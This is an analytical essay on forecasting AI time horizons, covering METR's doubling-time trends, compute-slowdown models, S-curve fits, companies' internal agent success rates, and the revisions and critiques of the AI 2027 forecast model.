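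*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a LessWrong post, argues that recovery from errors can never be perfect. Today's language models choose their outputs partly at random, and the author knows of no method that reduces an error rate to exactly zero. If some errors can't be repaired, one will occur on a long enough task.

That conclusion requires the risk per hour to stay above some minimum. If the risk falls quickly enough during a project, the total risk can be finite even for an endless task. Ord now thinks that the risk does fall as a task goes on, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. AI systems do better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than a constant rate predicts, and worse on shorter ones. Hamilton's model is

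p = e^(−(λt)^κ)

where a κ of 1 means a constant risk and a lower κ means that the risk declines. *The Half-Life Tax*, a summary of these results, puts κ at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AI systems and 0.37 for people. At ten times the 50% horizon, a system with a constant risk succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. A κ of 0.7 gives about 3%, and the human value gives about 20%.

This decline is too slow to produce an infinite horizon, because success under Hamilton's formula always falls to zero eventually. It also does not make growth superexponential, because halving λ still doubles the horizon for a fixed κ, and κ apparently does not change with model size.

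A faster decline in the risk of a fatal error within each project would have a very different effect. Suppose an AI system builds tests and learns the code as it works, so this risk halves every 69 hours. Suppose also that each new generation starts with half the initial risk of the last.

| Initial risk per hour | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 11.1% | 6.5 hours |
| 5.5% | 13 hours |
| 2.8% | 29 hours |
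| 1.4% | 69 hours |
| 0.69% | Infinite |

The last system still makes fatal errors, but it avoids them half the time even on an endless task. The example supports Kokotajlo's idea of a jump to tasks of any length. It fits less well with Lifland's expectation of a gradual transition, because the horizon roughly doubles at every step until the last one. Measurements of the first three generations would show almost perfect exponential growth.

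Scoring also affects how much harder a longer task is. The LessWrong post on random errors gives the example of extending a video game from a couple of levels to many, which adds steps without making any of them much harder. If every level has to work, even a small risk of failure per level means that a long enough game will probably fail. If the scorer accepts a game in which 80% of the levels work, a system that gets 90% of them right can pass however long the game is. METR's tasks include both kinds of scoring.

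The post concludes that the shape of growth depends on what currently limits AI. Horizons should keep growing exponentially if the limit is random errors. If it is the difficulty of the steps, growth should become superexponential as AI reaches human ability, until random errors become the limit again. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in METR's data, because its eight-hour tasks have both more steps and much harder steps than its three-second tasks.

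## Arguments that doublings get slower

The main arguments for slower doublings concern what AI companies put into their systems. Companies cannot increase their computing power severalfold every year forever, and a new training technique may give its largest gains early on. Doublings could therefore take longer even if each one required no more new skills than the last. *AI 2027* gave slowing growth a weight of only 10%.

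### What happens when compute growth slows

The most explicit version of the computing argument comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from two ways to lengthen the horizon: train with more computing power, or find algorithms that make better use of it. If C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, effective compute is A × C, and

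growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm, so a drop from fourfold to twofold a year halves growth. The number γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. The paper uses a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

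where E is the compute spent on experiments. A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio is steady only when A grows at λ/β times the rate of E, and with compute growing as fast as it does now, A settles at that rate within months. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the result is

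growth of horizon = γ (1 + λ/β) g

Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth if γ stays constant. Whitfill and his co-authors argue that γ has stayed constant, because the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025.

The paper estimates γ at 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months if compute grows fourfold a year, which is close to METR's original estimate of seven months. If compute only doubled each year, the horizon would double every 13.6 months.

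A single drop in compute growth would produce a breakpoint, after which time horizons would keep growing exponentially but at a slower rate. Their growth would be subexponential only while compute growth kept falling. That decline could last for years, because companies could approach the limit of what investors will fund gradually. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that continued scaling after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

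Whitfill and colleagues projected the delay using OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, as The Information reported them. In their projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. The 50% horizon reaches one month of work in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than in a simple extrapolation. Delays are longer for more distant milestones because more of the doublings happen after the slowdown.

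These dates already look too late, because the horizon has grown faster than the trend they are based on. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach a one-week horizon around 2028, about 14 months before a one-month horizon. The compute slowdown would delay that by another two years. But according to Faisal, recent systems already had a horizon of about a week in November 2026.

The calculation in the next table starts again from a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. In the last two columns, compute growth halves in January 2028, a drop whose size is only illustrative, and the doubling time rises to 7.2 months.

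| 50% horizon | No slowdown | Compute growth halves | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | July 2027 | July 2027 | None |
| One year | July 2028 | February 2029 | 6 months |
| Ten years | July 2029 | February 2031 | 18 months |
| 1,200 years | August 2031 | March 2035 | 43 months |

How much a compute slowdown matters to a forecast depends heavily on the time horizon required. A forecaster who thinks a time horizon of a few months is enough to automate coding can almost ignore a slowdown in 2028.

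### Is horizon growth really proportional to compute growth?

Whitfill and his co-authors tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in training compute. If γ is constant, a plot of horizon against compute should be a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

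A single slope for all 30 data points explains 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend flattens at the highest levels of compute, perhaps because Meta trained the larger Llama models on the same amount of text as the smaller ones, which is an inefficient use of compute. Correcting for this raises the share explained to 95%.

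A curve with falling returns fits slightly better still, at 97%. If returns do fall, the slowdown causes longer delays, such as seven years instead of two for a one-week horizon. Most of the horizons in this test are estimated from other benchmarks. The team ran METR's tasks only on the Llama models, and less carefully than METR usually does. The paper does not treat the evidence as decisive.

With γ at 0.454 and algorithms held fixed, doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much training compute. Few companies could afford many such doublings, so the forecast depends on how fast algorithms improve. The basic model assumes that only computing power limits the speed of algorithmic improvement, which leaves out the possibility that AI researchers speed it up without more chips.

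An appendix adds human researchers to the model. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, if OpenAI's staff keeps growing by its usual 60% a year. But AI agents could make research labour grow much faster than that. With the appendix's numbers, labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold.

That figure is no longer absurd. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent activity for every day of human labour in the company's research organization. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. Running time is a poor measure of useful labour, though. OpenAI also expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

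Past data are only a weak test of whether time horizons grow in proportion to compute, because any two quantities that grow exponentially look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. A slowdown in compute growth would be a better test, but it has not happened yet, and OpenAI reports that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025. Fast horizon growth in 2026 is therefore no evidence against the slowdown that the paper expects around 2028.

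The speed-up since 2024 is a more serious problem for the claim that horizon growth is strictly proportional to compute growth. *METR Time Horizons* points out that horizons began growing faster while growth in compute costs did not speed up. If the claim were true, cutting the doubling time from seven months to three and a half would have required compute growth to rise from about fourfold a year to sixteenfold. Something other than total compute must have contributed, and many forecasters think it was a gain that companies can make only once.

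### A gain that happens only once

The one-off gain would come from scaling up reinforcement learning, which was the basis of Hilton's argument against superexponential fits. Companies used little computing power for it at first, so that amount could grow much faster than total computing power for a while.

Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and that amount grows 40-fold a year while total training compute grows fourfold. Reinforcement learning's share would rise tenfold a year and reach half after 20 months. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow little faster than the total, so its growth would slow to about fourfold a year. If the earlier, faster growth had been causing the horizon's rapid rise, doublings would start to take longer at about the same time, even though the company never cut reinforcement learning compute.

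*METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that growth would begin to slow that year and return fully to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. Even so, two years of doubling every three and a half months leave the horizon about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months. A forecaster who expects the faster growth to end should therefore extend the seven-month trend from today's horizon, not from where the earlier trend would have put it.

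The post mentions another possible one-off gain, from companies letting models use more computing power while working on an answer. Toby Ord has suggested that this is the main cause of recent progress. This use of computing power also cannot keep growing faster than everything else, because someone has to pay for it each time the model runs.

The timing of the speed-up roughly fits the reinforcement learning explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. But it dates a 90% acceleration in Epoch's own capabilities index to April 2024, five months before that release. Both dates come from noisy data, so the gap doesn't refute the explanation, though it allows for other causes.

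Evidence from 2025 suggests that reinforcement learning helped less than some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having thought that scaling it up might bring a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of little more than two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and saw no very large jumps despite large increases in reinforcement learning. This weakens the case that reinforcement learning gave a huge temporary boost. If the boost was modest, growth should slow only modestly when it ends.

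The 80% horizon showed some early signs of slowing. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* thought it had barely moved after GPT-4, then rose quickly, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, compared with 20 minutes for the previous best systems, including o3. Measured from the release of o3 to that of GPT-5, this increase implies a doubling time of almost a year. The 50% horizon rose from 92 to 137 minutes over the same period, a doubling time of six and a half months. Two systems are far too few to establish a trend, but the difference is a reason to check the horizons at both success rates before concluding that growth has not slowed.

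Measurements of the 50% horizon from 2026 show no return so far to the slower rate of one doubling every seven months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. At the slower rate, the best horizon would have reached about 17 hours a year later, but METR's November 2026 update puts it at about 40. Growth from 320 minutes to 40 hours in a year is 2.9 doublings, or about one every four months. The comparison mixes two task sets, and METR had warned in May that its older set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Still, if growth had fully returned to the slower rate, the measured increase would have to be too large by more than a factor of two.

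Another one-off gain may have delayed the slowdown. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests such a gain to explain a sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that it previously couldn't use well. gw treats this as the default explanation until someone offers a better one, not as an established fact.

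If gw is right, extending OpenAI's 2026 pace would repeat the mistake Hilton warned about in 2025. But more than a year of fast growth followed Hilton's warning. Two one-off gains in a row also make a third more plausible, and if AI normally progresses in bursts, a forecaster who subtracts every burst from the trend will predict too little progress.

### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

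Ge and colleagues made the strongest claim about slowing in February 2026, when they argued that the data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. A later version for the machine learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Both versions rely on a logistic curve with an inflection point in June 2025, whereas METR's original paper had found one far in the future.

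The disagreement probably comes from how the two teams measured errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a factor-of-two miss counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and his co-authors fitted their logistic curve to the horizon itself, so the same proportional miss counts more for systems with longer horizons. Predicting eight minutes for GPT-4 instead of four is an error of a whole doubling but adds only 16 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting 180 minutes for a 160-minute system is an error of about a sixth of a doubling and adds 400.

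The shape of the fitted curve therefore depends largely on the newest systems. Between September 2024 and November 2025, the horizon rose by a fairly steady number of minutes each month. A logistic curve is almost straight around its inflection point, so the best fit puts that point in this period. Noisy exponential data could easily produce the same result, because a few points near the end can look straight on a linear scale.

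On this measure, the logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is biased toward the logistic curve, which has an extra parameter and was the only curve fitted to minimise that error. The paper acknowledges both problems. It also calls continued exponential growth plausible and says it aims to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of its own.

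Even so, before the paper appeared, AI had already passed the ceiling of roughly four hours that its curve implied. The paper's data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on November 19, 2025. METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart a month later, and AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives that model's horizon as four hours and 50 minutes.

METR points out that small changes in the data can move a fitted ceiling enormously. This is as much a problem for ruling out a plateau as for predicting one.

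The paper's two-part model avoids the low ceiling by separating basic abilities from reasoning:

horizon = γ1 × b(t) × (1 + γ2 × r(t))

Both b and r rise from 0 to 1, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. r applies only to models that reason before they answer. Multiplying the two reflects the reasonable idea that reasoning training makes a strong base model much more useful but cannot substitute for one.

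This model also predicted a ceiling on time horizons, which later measurements can test. At the inflection point for reasoning, r is one half. If basic abilities have levelled off by then, the horizon cannot double again, because 1 + γ2 is always less than twice 1 + γ2/2. The paper's projection stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. An exponential that starts at GPT-5's 137 minutes and doubles every 196 days reaches about seven hours by that month. This puts the ceiling at roughly 15 hours, well below a horizon of a work week in November.

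The fitted dates were wrong, but the mechanism could still be right. If gw's account of pretraining is correct, basic abilities only appeared to level off in late 2024 because OpenAI had stopped improving them for a while.

Slowing from this mechanism would also be hard to notice at first. If five technologies mature one after another, and the doubling time is 4 months while all five are improving, the paper's theorem implies that the doubling time rises to 5 months, then 6.7, 10 and 20, before the curve levels off. METR's error bars are wide enough that a forecaster could easily miss the step from 4 months to 5, and most of the slowing comes after that step.

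### Horizons in companies' own work

Companies' records of their own research provide evidence that does not depend on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too high. Naam claims both that AI has much shorter horizons on real work and that those horizons grow more slowly.

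The first claim is that AI time horizons are much shorter on companies' internal work than benchmark scores imply. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best system in September 2026. Naam's central estimates for internal work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so the benchmark-based horizon was 133 and 177 times as long. The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when Naam compared each company's work with the estimated horizon of its own models.

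The smaller ratios are more informative. METR's latest 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter. That puts the 80% horizon at about seven to ten hours, or 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The much larger headline ratio depends on an estimate of 26.7 hours, which is several times higher than METR's measurements suggest.

Even a 33-fold gap is large, but METR has never presented its horizons as applying to all work. METR explains on its page that AI performs worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic test. It also found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though the horizon lengths differed greatly. A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so at the current pace it delays a real-work milestone by 18 months without changing the shape of the curve.

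Naam says OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports how often agents completed delegated research tasks without anyone stepping in. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

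A METR-style logistic curve through the middle of those two ranges gives the horizons in the table. The last row covers the case where 15% of the tasks were impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing file or a nonsensical request.

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
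| 80%, leaving out impossible tasks | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |

The 80% figures are close to Naam's estimate of 12 minutes and support the claim that this horizon grew slowly. But the 50% horizon in the same data doubled every five months, which is slower than METR's figure of 3.6 months and faster than its original seven. The 50% horizon grew faster than the 80% horizon because success improved more on the longer tasks, which made the fitted curve flatter.

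The 80% horizon is also the less reliable of the two. Estimating it requires extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, and the result is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent can fail only another 5% and still reach 80%. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections critics raised, along with doubts about using Epoch AI's index and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies.

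Changes in what people ask agents to do make both rates uncertain. OpenAI's September report found that researchers delegated longer and more ambitious tasks as agents improved, which lowers success rates at any given level of ability. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would raise success rates. The mix of tasks matters because success rates vary so much between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

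Newsroom America notes that progress on real work could well stay slower, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choices that no program can check, such as which research direction to pursue.

Measurements at two dates give only one average doubling time. Even if that average is longer than other estimates, it doesn't show that doublings are getting slower. Evidence of subexponential growth would need at least one more comparable measurement, showing that later doublings took longer.

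Anthropic's figures are less detailed but suggest rapid change there. The Rundown AI reports that, by the company's own assessment, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings, so the share cannot be converted into a time horizon. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its newest model, finds that AI has automated some parts of AI research but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end.

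## Setting the probabilities in AI 2027

Neither past data nor argument settles what shape the growth will take, so a forecaster who wants to predict a date has to judge how likely each shape is. Lifland and Jurkovic published their probabilities in April 2025, along with the code that converted them into dates.

| Shape, before any help from AI | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45% | 50% |
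| Superexponential, each doubling 10% shorter | 45% | 40% |
| Subexponential, each doubling 10% longer | 10% | 10% |

Lifland and Jurkovic nearly agreed on the shape of time-horizon growth but differed much more on the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central estimate was 80 times Jurkovic's.

### Where the weights came from

The two forecasters chose these percentages by judgment, not by fitting curves to data. Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that superexponential growth had seemed likely, but that there might not be much evidence for it and many people disagreed, so they gave the two main shapes similar weights. They chose the 10% shrinkage because it seemed roughly reasonable. The 45% weight therefore reflects other people's opinions as well as the evidence about AI.

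The written forecast gives two reasons to expect each doubling to come faster than the last. First, METR's measured horizons had recently doubled about twice as fast as over the whole period since 2019. More training on long, multi-step tasks could explain the speedup, but Lifland and Jurkovic warned that the faster rate was based on few data points. Second, they thought that, for people, one-month and two-month tasks differ less in difficulty than one-day and two-day tasks do. They were unsure whether this also applies to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

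In footnotes, the forecasters add the argument that superhuman AI should have an infinite horizon, though they doubted its relevance to the horizons they were forecasting. They also suggest that growth could slow if each longer horizon requires large amounts of training on tasks of that length.

The probability given to superexponential growth later doubled, mostly for reasons other than new measurements. In December 2025, the forecasters wrote in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that they should have given it more than 45%. They had thought further about infinite horizons and about skills that carry over to longer tasks. By August 2026, Lifland put it at about 90%, though in a newer model that measures doublings against research progress.

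### One run of the simulation

Lifland and Jurkovic ran their forecast many times with different random draws. Each run has seven steps, shown here with 80% intervals in brackets.

1. Choose a shape at random, using the weights above.
2. Draw the current doubling time (2.5 to 9 months).
3. Draw the 80% horizon that a superhuman coder needs (one month to 1,200 years of work for Lifland, 16 hours to two years for Jurkovic).
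4. Calculate how long the doublings from 15 minutes to that horizon take.
5. Add time to make the system fast and cheap enough (half a month to 30 months).
6. Subtract the lead that companies' internal systems have over released ones (about a week to six months).
7. Draw how much a superhuman coder would speed up software research (2.5 to 40 times for Lifland, 2 to 20 times for Jurkovic), and shorten the total to account for AI's growing help along the way.

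A run might draw the exponential shape, a doubling time of six months and a required horizon of two years of work, or 4,000 hours. Reaching that horizon from 15 minutes takes 14 doublings, or 84 months. Adding five months for speed and cost and subtracting two for the internal lead gives 87 months. With Lifland's central values for AI's help, the published code shortens this to 46 months, so the superhuman coder arrives in January 2029.

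The example leaves out one more adjustment, for slower growth in investment and staff. The forecasters expected companies to struggle to keep increasing both at the same rate, so they halved the growth of computing power from 2029 and the human contribution to progress from about 2028.

The required horizon in step 3 is as much a judgement as the shape. Lifland first estimated that a superhuman coder must reliably do real projects that take the best people six months. Lifland then raised this to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback and the people METR timed were not the best and did not know the code. Jurkovic pointed out that those people had a horizon of only about 90 minutes when scored like an AI system. AI might therefore outperform people on many coding tasks long before it reaches a horizon of years.

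With Lifland's inputs, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. Lifland's overall median was later, 2030, mainly because factors outside the model seemed more likely to slow progress than to speed it up.

### Why the "exponential" runs speed up too

Step 7 applies to runs of every shape. With Lifland's central values, AI's help makes overall AI progress 1.05 times as fast at the start and 4.75 times as fast at the end. In an exponential run with a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, the first doubling takes 4.3 months, and by the end each takes less than a month. "Exponential" in this forecast means that each doubling requires the same amount of progress, not the same amount of time. After titotal objected to the label, the forecasters added a note that it describes growth before AI helps with research.

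Even the subexponential runs speed up eventually. With the same central values and the ten-year target, the doubling time lengthens from just over four months to about nine, then shortens to about five as AI contributes more to research.

The bug in the published code overstated how much AI speeds up software research. Halfway to the superhuman coder, software research ran 3.06 times as fast as without AI, instead of the intended 1.87. As a result, the speedup shortened a run with the central values by 48% instead of 35%. The example run should have ended in December 2029, eleven months later than it did.

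### How much the weights matter

The next table shows how the median changes when only the shape weights vary. It uses Lifland's intervals for the doubling time and the required horizon, and leaves out steps 5 to 7. Times are approximate and counted from March 2025.

| Superexponential | Exponential | Subexponential | Median time to the required horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 40 months |
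| 45% | 45% | 10% | 55 months |
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 79 months |

The weights most affect the chance of an early date. About 41% of superexponential runs reach the required horizon by the end of 2027, compared with 10% of exponential ones. At Lifland's weights, four-fifths of the runs that meet this deadline are superexponential. Someone who rejects superexponential growth but accepts the other inputs therefore loses most of the model's support for 2027.

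Some readers rejected the curve. *The practical value of flawed models* is sympathetic to the project but finds the curve suspicious, and reports running the code with the curve's probability set to about zero.

### The May 2025 revision

Lifland revised the model a month after publication. Peter Johnson, a reader who had examined the code, suggested or inspired all the changes. Lifland used 5,000 simulations to measure how each change affected the median.

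| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about how much each doubling shrinks | 1 month later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |
| New assumptions about the growth of staff and computing power | None |

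Together the changes moved the median by 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029, though their separate effects do not add up to exactly 18 months. The 80% interval became April 2026 to 2052.

The biggest change corrected the April model's assumption that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast for as long as the speedup lasted. But improvements get harder to find. Suppose a company has accumulated four years' worth of research effort, and each doubling of that total gives the same gain. The next gain takes four years without AI, or two if AI doubles the company's effort. The gain after that needs eight more years' worth of effort, which takes four years even with AI.

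The second change was to when growth could become superexponential. In April, each run was either superexponential from the start or never became so. In May, Lifland made superexponential growth less likely at the current time horizon and more likely at longer ones. Only 25% of runs now began with shrinking doubling times. Most of the others began with exponential growth and switched later, at a randomly chosen horizon. By titotal's reading of the code, about 90% of runs would eventually become superexponential, double the April share. The forecast still moved later, because most of those runs first went through a period of slower, exponential growth.

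titotal found the delayed switch hard to justify. If growth is still exponential today, the recent speed-up in METR's data cannot be evidence for it, which leaves only the argument that long tasks are easier to extend. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that this argument really is stronger at long horizons. Going from 100 years to 1,000 seemed to them much easier than going from one day to ten, while they were less sure about going from one week to ten. Given that view, a delayed start makes more sense than the April rule, which applied the same shrinkage from 15 minutes onward.

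Lifland also ran the revised model with each source of speedup removed. In the central example from earlier, which used the April model's intended formula for AI's help, removing automation feedback delays the superhuman coder by 13 months, removing inherent superexponentiality delays it by two years, and removing both delays it by just over four years.

In June 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the revised probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at about 25% to 40%. The range covers the time-horizon model and a second model, which Lifland trusted more. That model starts from the date when AI reaches top scores on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research tasks, and then adds time for harder features of real work, such as large codebases and vague goals. They said the probability would be significantly lower, but still above 10%, for someone very confident that growth is not inherently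 superexponential.

### titotal's objections to the reasons

titotal's critique appeared in June 2025 and mostly concerned the April version. It went through the forecasters' reasons for superexponential growth and argued that none of them supported the particular curve they had chosen.

One of those reasons, given in a footnote, was that companies now release new models sooner after training them, and that accounting for this would make the trend look more superexponential. titotal showed that accounting for it can make the trend look less superexponential. Suppose a company finishes one model in January 2023 and releases it seven months later, then finishes another in January 2025 and releases it after one month. The models were finished 24 months apart but released only 18 months apart, so a chart of release dates makes progress look faster than it was. The forecasters accepted this and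 marked the argument as mistaken.

The recent speed-up in METR's data was also weak support. As titotal pointed out, it could be a temporary boost or the start of a faster exponential trend, and even a real upward bend would fit many curves besides the model's. Johnson added that using the speed-up as evidence involved double counting, because the model already assumed that AI was speeding up research, which could account for some of the faster doubling. The same data could not fully count as evidence that longer horizons are inherently easier to double. By December the AI Futures Project agreed that the recent data were not strong evidence and said it relied more on the conceptual arguments.

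titotal also doubted that long tasks are easier to extend. An amateur can often finish a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job requires someone with years of experience. Tutorials and worked examples are also much more common for short tasks, and AI systems learn from enormous numbers of examples. This is an objection to the shape itself, since a shortage of training examples could make later doublings harder. The forecasters' reply, that planning and error correction carry over from one long task to another, is plausible, but neither side had measurements to settle the question.

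Only the infinite-horizon argument required a curve that reaches infinity. The forecasters doubted its relevance in April but later made it their main argument. Even if it is right, it does not imply that every doubling from 15 minutes upward takes 10% less time than the last.

Lifland's own intuitions about how hard different doublings are don't fit that rule either. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave a shrinkage of about 7% per doubling, but comparing the latter with the step from one year to four years gave about 30%. The project tried other formulas, but none was both as simple and a better fit, so it kept the rule for its next model, with a central shrinkage of 8%.

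titotal was therefore right that the exact curve was arbitrary, and the forecasters largely conceded this. That does not refute superexponential growth in general. It does mean that a forecaster who believes in it should consider several curves, which can give quite different dates, instead of varying only the shrinkage rate of one.

### Starting from a shorter horizon

titotal's best-known objection was that the forecast hardly depends on the starting horizon. In December the forecasters gave a different answer from Lifland's in May: anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling.

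Their example starts from a horizon of one millisecond, almost 20 doublings below 15 minutes, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon reaches 15 minutes in less than four years. The forecasters would instead set the length of the first doubling so that doublings take five months once the horizon reaches 15 minutes. The first doubling then takes 40 months, and the horizon takes about 29 years to reach 15 minutes.

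This answer works because it ties the doubling time to AI capabilities rather than to the date when someone runs the simulation, and both conceptual arguments for superexponential growth are about capabilities. So titotal's objection applies to how people could use the April code, by changing the starting horizon and leaving everything else alone, but not to the superexponential shape.

The forecasters' answer also implies a claim about past growth. If the doubling time depends on the horizon, the same rule should roughly describe how AI reached a time horizon of 15 minutes.

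### The fit to earlier years

titotal tested this by running the model backwards from 2025. The superexponential curve missed METR's earlier horizons badly, while the "exponential" one came reasonably close.

The model also implied that AI research in 2022 moved only about 0.6 times as fast as it would have without AI. That contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

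Both problems came largely from the bug in the formula for AI's help. The published code multiplied the whole research speed by a constant factor for each step forward, so going backwards pushed the speed below 1, the speed without AI. Lifland had meant to multiply only the extra speed that AI provides. Running the central case backwards by half as much progress as remained before the superhuman coder gives a research speed of 0.40 with the published formula and 1.01 with the intended one. The second figure means AI provides almost no help, which is believable for early language models.

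With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits METR's earlier horizons much better. The exponential curve fits the points from 2024 onward better than before, but the first three points worse. The AI Futures Project admits that the good superexponential fit was partly luck, because nobody had checked it before publication. The error that titotal's test exposed was in the automation feedback, not in the inherent shape.

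The exponential curve fits poorly for a different reason. The forecasters used a doubling time of 4.5 months, which gave some weight to the fast recent trend, and extended it over the whole forecast. titotal objected that anyone forecasting many years ahead should estimate the long-run rate. The forecasters partly accepted this objection to their parameter, and by December 2025 they had raised their median doubling time to between 5.5 and 6 months. Horizons have since doubled faster than that, so the original 4.5 months has so far been closer than the revised estimate.

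The forecasters also argued that nobody should reject a curve only because it misses the oldest points. Those points come from a different kind of task, and the forecasters found it odd to credit GPT-3 with any 80% horizon, even one of two seconds. This is fair, but if the early data are too poor to count against superexponential growth, a good fit to them also adds little support for it.

### How the forecasters presented the curve

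titotal's other complaint was that the forecast looked more rigorous than it was. The clearest example was the time-horizon graph on the *AI 2027* website, which did not come from the simulation. Lifland had drawn a simplified curve by a separate method and ran out of time to replace it. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, the writer who turned the scenario into its final prose, then shared versions of the graph and said that new AI systems seemed to match its curve.

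The AI Futures Project apologized and later found another bug. According to the caption, each doubling of the horizon was 15% easier than the last, but in the code, the 15% applied to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. The project argued that the mistake had understated its case, because the graph showed higher horizons in 2025 than the simulation's typical path. New systems that matched the graph were therefore ahead of the model.

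That defense concerns the speed of progress, and the project conceded that the new points were mostly evidence about the doubling time rather than about superexponential growth. The project later estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events have moved at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which also concerns speed. A forecast can get the pace roughly right while assuming the wrong growth curve, especially over the first few doublings.

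titotal argued that people should not base life decisions on a model without strong theory or successful tests behind it. The forecasters answered that many decisions depend on AI timelines anyway. Someone deciding whether to start law school is implicitly guessing whether AI will transform the profession before the degree pays off. The forecasters preferred combining intuition with a model to using intuition alone. This is a good reason to build a model, but readers also need to know how much of the forecast is intuition. In December 2025 the forecasters added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

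### What moved the date to November 2029

Correcting the bug that titotal had found moved the time-horizon model's median by nine months. Together, that correction, the May changes and a few small fixes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

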